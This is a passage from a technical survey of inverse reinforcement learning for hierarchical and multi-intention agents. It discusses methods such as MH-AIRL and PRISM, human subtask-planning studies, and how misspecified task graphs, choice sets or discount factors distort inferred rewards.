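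The method alternates between guessing the hidden codes for each demonstration with its current model and improving the model as if those guesses were correct. One network learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour, while the policy learns to produce behaviour that this network can't distinguish from the demonstrations. At the optimum, the network also gives the recovered reward, which depends on the state, the action, the task, and the previous and current options.

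The researchers tested MH-AIRL on three simulated walking robots and on a kitchen task in which a robot carries out four of seven subtasks, such as opening the microwave, in a required order. On the kitchen task, human demonstrations scored 400, MH-AIRL scored 353, and the best earlier hierarchical method in the comparison scored 205. Without the hidden task code, MH-AIRL scored 84 because it could learn only an average of the different orders.

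These scores measure how well the learned policy performs, not whether the subtasks or rewards match the demonstrator's. In another test, the demonstrations showed an agent travelling to 100 different goals using only horizontal and vertical moves. MH-AIRL found four options, one for each direction, and reusing them made learning much faster in two new mazes. But options that help to reproduce behaviour may reveal little about its purpose. In the taxi problem, these four would correspond to North, South, East and West, not to Navigate(Red) or Get.

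### One reward for each hidden intention

Researchers who study animals often want to infer an animal's purpose more than its skill. They assume that the animal has a few intentions, each with its own reward, and switches between them. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) assumes that the chance of switching depends only on the current intention. It fits this model to the behavior of mice choosing between two waterspouts, where the side that gave water changed from time to time. Under one of the inferred intentions, a mouse usually stayed with a spout that had just given water and switched after a failure, which is the best strategy for this task.

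As in BIHRL, the observer has to consider every possible sequence of hidden choices. With three intentions and 500 steps there are $3^{500}$ sequences, but running totals reduce the work to about $500 \times 3^2 = 4{,}500$ calculations. This model has no memory beyond the current intention, so it can't represent a mouse that becomes more likely to stop looking for water the more it drinks.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, let a small neural network with memory estimate the intention at each step. Their method, PRISM, combines the network's estimate with how well each intention explains the observed action. If $f_k$ is the network's probability for intention $k$ at step $i$, and $\pi_k$ is the Boltzmann policy for that intention's reward, the weight of intention $k$ is

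$$w_{ik} = \frac{f_k\,\pi_k(a_i|s_i)}{\sum_j f_j\,\pi_j(a_i|s_i)}$$

Suppose the network gives a mouse a 50% chance of seeking water, 30% of going home and 20% of exploring. If the mouse would make the observed turn with probability 0.8 when seeking water, 0.1 when going home and 0.35 when exploring, the weights become 80%, 6% and 14%. PRISM then updates each intention's reward using all the steps, weighted by that intention's weight at each step, and repeats the process.

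Each reward in PRISM comes from a policy computed as if its intention will last forever, so the policy does not count reward earned under later intentions. A MAXQ subtask also does not count reward that arrives after it ends, but its termination predicate specifies when it ends. PRISM's intentions have no termination predicate, so the observer learns when an intention tends to end but not what would complete it.

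Sheng and colleagues applied PRISM to ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours exploring a dark labyrinth with water at one location. With three intentions, the inferred rewards corresponded to seeking water, going home and exploring. On held-out data, PRISM gave the mice's actions a typical probability of about 52%, compared with 42% for a single reward and 48% for a 2025 method by Ke and colleagues. That method is also named SWIRL but is unrelated to the SWIRL for robots.

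The comparison may make PRISM look better than it is. In the labyrinth test, the network's input at each step includes the action that the intention is supposed to explain, and the reported likelihood appears to depend on this input. With one intention for each of the four possible actions, the model could score almost perfectly without identifying any goals. The match between the inferred rewards and the places where the mice drank or went home is better evidence that the intentions are real.

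The observer also has to decide how many intentions there are. In recordings of people operating robot arms, PRISM's score kept rising as the number increased from two to six. Sheng and colleagues showed four, which they could recognise as approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. With five or more, the segments became too short to interpret, and the new categories mostly captured small adjustments of the gripper.

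Rewards can also change gradually. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes behaviour as a changing mixture of reusable patterns and uses the mixture's weights to infer how the reward changes over time. Inferring the reward this way is practical only when the states are discrete. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, allow for both sudden switches and gradual changes. Their method found a small set of objectives that mice switched between while hunting crickets, and it tracked how rewards shifted as mice gained experience in a labyrinth.

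## What reward inference gets wrong when the assumed hierarchy is wrong

An observer who infers rewards with a task graph relies on three premises:

1. The agent works on its task one subtask at a time.
2. The observer's graph is the graph the agent follows.
3. Within each subtask, the agent chooses nearly as well as it can.

Any of the three premises can be false on its own, but if all are true, the graph explains why the agent never considers some actions, and the reward explains how it chooses among the rest. Gao and colleagues take the first two premises from domain knowledge by supplying both the graph and a subtask label for every step.

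### Whether people plan by subtasks

The first premise has good support for people, at least in small puzzles. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) defines the best hierarchy as the one that makes the solutions to a set of tasks easiest to find. In a building with several rooms, the best hierarchy has subtasks that lead to the doorways. A simulated learner with those subtasks found the shortest routes sooner than a flat learner, while one whose subtasks led to the corners of rooms learned more slowly than the flat learner.

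They then ran four experiments to see whether people find such hierarchies. In the first, 40 people learned which of a town's ten locations were next to each other, without seeing a map, and then chose a site for a bus stop that would save them steps on later deliveries. The town had two halves joined by a single link. After an adjustment for chance, people's first choice was one of the two locations at that link 4.4 times as often as the other locations. In the second experiment, ten people had to name locations on the shortest route between two points, in any order, and they tended to name the bottleneck first. In the third, 21 people judged whether a location was on the shortest route, and they answered faster when it was the bottleneck.

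The fourth experiment shows how assuming a hierarchy can mislead an observer. Thirty-five people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Its best hierarchy has three regions, one for each position of the largest disc. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one that crossed between regions once and one that crossed twice. Seventeen people mostly used the single crossing and seven mostly used the other solution. Since both take the same number of moves, a flat observer would have to conclude that the 17 liked the arrangements of discs along their route. But an observer who assumed that everyone used the best hierarchy would also often be wrong, because those 17 were fewer than half of the participants.

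People's subtasks may also depend on what they want. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa et al., 2023) proposes that people pick subgoals that lead to good plans with little planning, averaged over all the tasks they expect to face. In a study with 806 participants and 30 layouts, this proposal fitted people's choices better than two rival theories, although a simple rule that favours places on many shortest routes fitted best. Tomov and colleagues found in 2020 that the tasks and rewards people encounter affect how they group places together. An observer who fixes the graph first and then fits a reward to it ignores the possibility that the reward helped determine the graph. *Learning to Decompose*, which cites both studies as evidence that people have consistent subgoal preferences, reports similar preferences in neural networks that learn to find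 routes.

There is also some evidence from the brain. In 2011 Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues had people play a delivery game that involved fetching a package and taking it to a house. Sometimes the package jumped to a new place, which changed the distance to the package but not the length of the whole trip. A flat learner would have no reason to react to this change. *A neural model of hierarchical reinforcement learning* describes the aim as finding pseudo-reward signals linked to completing subtasks. According to the review *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience*, errors in predicting pseudo-reward are associated with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain. This suggests that people track progress within a subtask, but an observer can't use it to work out which subtasks a particular person has.

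### When the observer's graph is not the agent's

A flat observer can mistake a habit for a preference. Cundy and Filan describe someone crossing a city who chooses between walking and taking a taxi, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be fastest. An observer who assumes the person considered the bicycle may conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis. The habitual detour in the previous section leads to the same mistake.

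An observer whose graph is too strict makes the opposite mistake. In the taxi problem, Navigate permits only the four moves. When a driver never attempts a Putdown during a drive, an observer with this graph therefore learns nothing about the penalty for an illegal one. The driver may hate leaving a passenger in the wrong place, but the observer will attribute the driver's behavior to the restriction in Navigate.

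The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the observer gives equal odds to two possible rewards for an illegal Putdown, −10 and −1, and watches a driver with $\beta = 1$ make the seven-move delivery from Red to Blue. Suppose also that each square on the way offers the same alternatives as the square below Red. If an illegal Putdown costs only 1, a driver who considers all six actions would try one about 18% of the time. The driver never does, so the heavier penalty becomes more likely:

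| What the observer assumes | Chances to attempt an illegal Putdown, per delivery | Probability of the −10 reward after one delivery | After five deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver considers all six actions at every step | 7 | 0.80 | more than 0.99 |
| The driver follows Dietterich's graph | 1 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| The driver can attempt a Putdown only at the destination | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

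Dietterich's graph allows one decision per delivery, because Put chooses between Navigate and Putdown before the drive begins. If the driver follows that graph, a flat observer, which assumes no hierarchy, counts this one decision as seven and becomes too confident in the reward it infers. An observer that uses the graph ignores most of the evidence if the driver actually reconsiders at every step.

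Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study the general case in which an observer is wrong about an agent's options in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. An observer who thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

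They tested this in four simulated grids that contained lava. A simulated person picked the best route from one set of options, and the observer interpreted the choice using another set. The loss in the table is the reward the observer gave up by not knowing the person's real options, averaged over 24 cases of each kind:

| Observer's set compared with the person's | Was the best option open to the person? | Average loss |
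|---|---|---|
| Smaller | yes | 0.04 |
| Larger | yes | −0.04 |
| Partly different | yes | −0.001 |
| Larger | no | 0.23 |
| Partly different | no | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. The average in the last row is high because of a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. In such cases, the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the observer considers, and the observer then infers the opposite of the truth. A task graph with the wrong subtasks could cause this kind of error, since it includes options the agent doesn't have and leaves out options it does have.

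Freedman and colleagues suggest that observers should err towards assuming too many options, which for a task graph means keeping an action when in doubt. This isn't always safe. The flat observer in Cundy and Filan's taxi test allowed for every action, yet became more confident with each trip that the true reward was wrong. Freedman and colleagues also report that observers who assume too few options tend to be overconfident. This can't be true at the extreme, because an observer who thinks the agent had only one option learns nothing from its choice.

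An advantage of a strict graph is that a single action can reveal that it is wrong. If the driver attempts a Putdown in the middle of a drive, the observer knows the graph is wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend falling back on some safe default in such cases. No action can contradict a flat model. But the observer won't discover the error in a strict graph if the driver dislikes the excluded action enough never to try it.

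The same problem arises in research on how people choose routes and activities. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of that research, warns that if the observer's description of the state is incomplete, the inferred reward can reflect the traveller's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences. A commuter who avoids a bridge because they believe it is closed would seem to dislike the bridge.

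### Three different rewards

Even when the graph is right, "the agent's reward" can mean three things:

- The environment's reward scores the whole task.
- The pseudo-reward ranks the endings of a subtask. The agent pursues it together with the real reward collected along the way.
- The reported reward is the one that best explains the behaviour under the observer's assumptions.

The environment's reward, the subtask's pseudo-reward and the reward an observer infers can all differ. The robot in the earlier example chooses between a short hallway, where it slips out one time in ten, and a safe one that takes three more steps. The environment's reward favours the short hallway, but if slipping out ends the subtask with a pseudo-reward of −100, the robot takes the safe one. An observer who assumes that the robot is maximising a single reward concludes that the penalty for a slip must be more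 than 30, because otherwise avoiding a one-in-ten risk would not be worth three extra steps. The true penalty is 2 and the pseudo-reward is −100, so the observer's figure need not match either, and watching the robot make the same choice again would not help.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that a wrong model of behaviour still implies a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the agent's own. When the two differ, more data gives a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

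Whether an error in the inferred reward matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any reward that helps to reproduce an agent's behaviour is enough for imitation, but understanding what the agent is trying to achieve requires the true reward. Gao and colleagues scored their inferred rewards against the environment's reward. In the ordinary taxi problem, doing well at each subtask is also best for the whole task, so their test could not show whether an observer had confused these two goals.

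### Separating an agent's planning from its reward

Observation alone cannot establish the third premise, that the agent is good at its subtasks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward into a policy. They suppose that the observer already knows the agent's policy $\pi$ perfectly and is looking for a pair that satisfies

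$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward. If the observer acts on a guess, the loss under some possible reward will be at least half of the worst possible loss.

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. For a taxi driver, they would be:

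- The driver wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The driver looks only one step ahead and gets a reward of 1 for each action they in fact take.
- The driver gets −1 for each of those actions, and always picks the action with the lowest reward.

Any planner-reward pair that fits the policy must contain enough information to reproduce it, and a short program can build each of these three pairs from the policy. So none of the three can be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both the planner and the reward of a sensible explanation also adds almost nothing to its length. For example, a competent driver who wants passengers to arrive behaves exactly like a driver who wants them never to arrive but always chooses the worst action for that goal.

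Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true description of a person is longer than the absurd ones, since it has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. The result also depends on the programming language, because a contrived language could make the true description very short. Still, the problem is harder to escape than the usual ambiguity in IRL, because watching the agent in more environments need not resolve it. A fixed routine can also describe the agent's behavior in those environments. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which cannot come from observation alone.

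Assuming a task graph only partly specifies how an agent makes decisions. The graph limits the options the agent considers and specifies when each subtask ends, but not whether the agent wants to succeed. A driver who wanted every subtask to go badly and always chose the worst child subtask would fit the same graph as a driver who wanted to succeed. Goal predicates can settle this by marking which endings count as success, but an observer who uses them assumes part of the reward instead of inferring it.

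The same problem arises if the observer also has to infer the graph. Like the fixed routine, a graph that permits only the action the agent took in each state is consistent with every possible reward. Cundy and Filan could infer a driver's options and reward together only because they narrowed down the possible options in advance.

### How much a small error matters

No model of human behaviour is exact, so an observer needs to know whether a roughly correct one is good enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for an observer with unlimited data:

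- A model in which the agent is perfectly optimal tolerates no error of any kind.
- The Boltzmann model leads to a reward with the right optimal policies only if, in every state, the agent's likeliest actions are the optimal ones. It ranks all policies correctly only if nothing but $\beta$ is wrong.
- Neither of these models, nor the maximum entropy model, tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

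A flat observer can also use the condition on the Boltzmann model to tell when it is safe to ignore a hierarchy. The ordinary taxi meets the condition, apart from ties between equally good moves, because a well-trained hierarchical driver's most likely move is also the best one for the whole task. A driver who reaches Blue by way of work does not meet it, and neither does a robot that always takes the nearer of two doors. The theorem assumes that behaviour depends only on the state, so it doesn't cover a half-trained driver whose next move depends on the stack.

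The third result is a warning about CHIRL, which discounts every drive as if it took a single step. The discount factor matters so much because of the one number per state that behaviour leaves undetermined even when the model is exactly right. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that this ambiguity takes the form of a "potential", $\Phi(s)$. Adding

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

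to the reward for each step leaves the behaviour unchanged. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and one square has a potential of 1,000, while all the others have 0. The taxi then gains 900 on entering the square and loses 1,000 on leaving it one step later, which discounting reduces to 900, so the two cancel. With $\gamma = 0.91$, the loss is 910 and each visit costs 10, as much as ten ordinary moves. An observer who wrongly assumes 0.9 can't tell these two rewards apart, although the real driver would treat them very differently.

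Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure errors in the inferred reward on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 is the greatest possible distance. The worst-case error is at least 0.5 if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are even slightly wrong. For the Boltzmann model and any other in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, even a tiny misreading of the policy can produce an error close to 1, because agents with weak but opposite preferences act almost identically.

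These are worst cases, and researchers disagree about how typical they are. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors. But they identify conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model, and support this with simulations and human data. Skalse and Abate object that the analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and that many of its results need a further mathematical condition that may not hold in practice.

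*Human irrationality* (2021) compares observers who know what kind of irrationality an agent has with observers who always assume the Boltzmann model. The wrong assumption harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted agent heads for a nearby reward because it can't see a much larger one further away, and the observer infers that the nearby reward must be almost as large. An agent in the middle of a subtask is similarly short-sighted, since it ignores any reward that arrives after the subtask ends. This favours using a task graph, as long as the graph is roughly right.

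A graph might also help by limiting which rewards the observer considers possible. Skalse and Abate note that their result about the discount factor may not apply if only one transition carries a reward, because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are best. Put would meet this condition for a fixed destination if its only reward were for a legal Putdown. But the limit only helps if the true reward is among those the observer allows, and the taxi also receives −1 for each move, so more than one transition carries a reward.

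Some recent work considers a range of possible answers. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses the centre of the set of all rewards that fit the behaviour under a given model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also treats the agent's beliefs about its environment as uncertain, and examines which actions the agent might take if conditions change. An observer who is unsure of the graph could similarly keep several graphs and trust only the conclusions they share. After five deliveries, the flat observer and the one with Dietterich's graph would both think the heavier penalty more likely, but the one with the strictest graph would still favour neither penalty.
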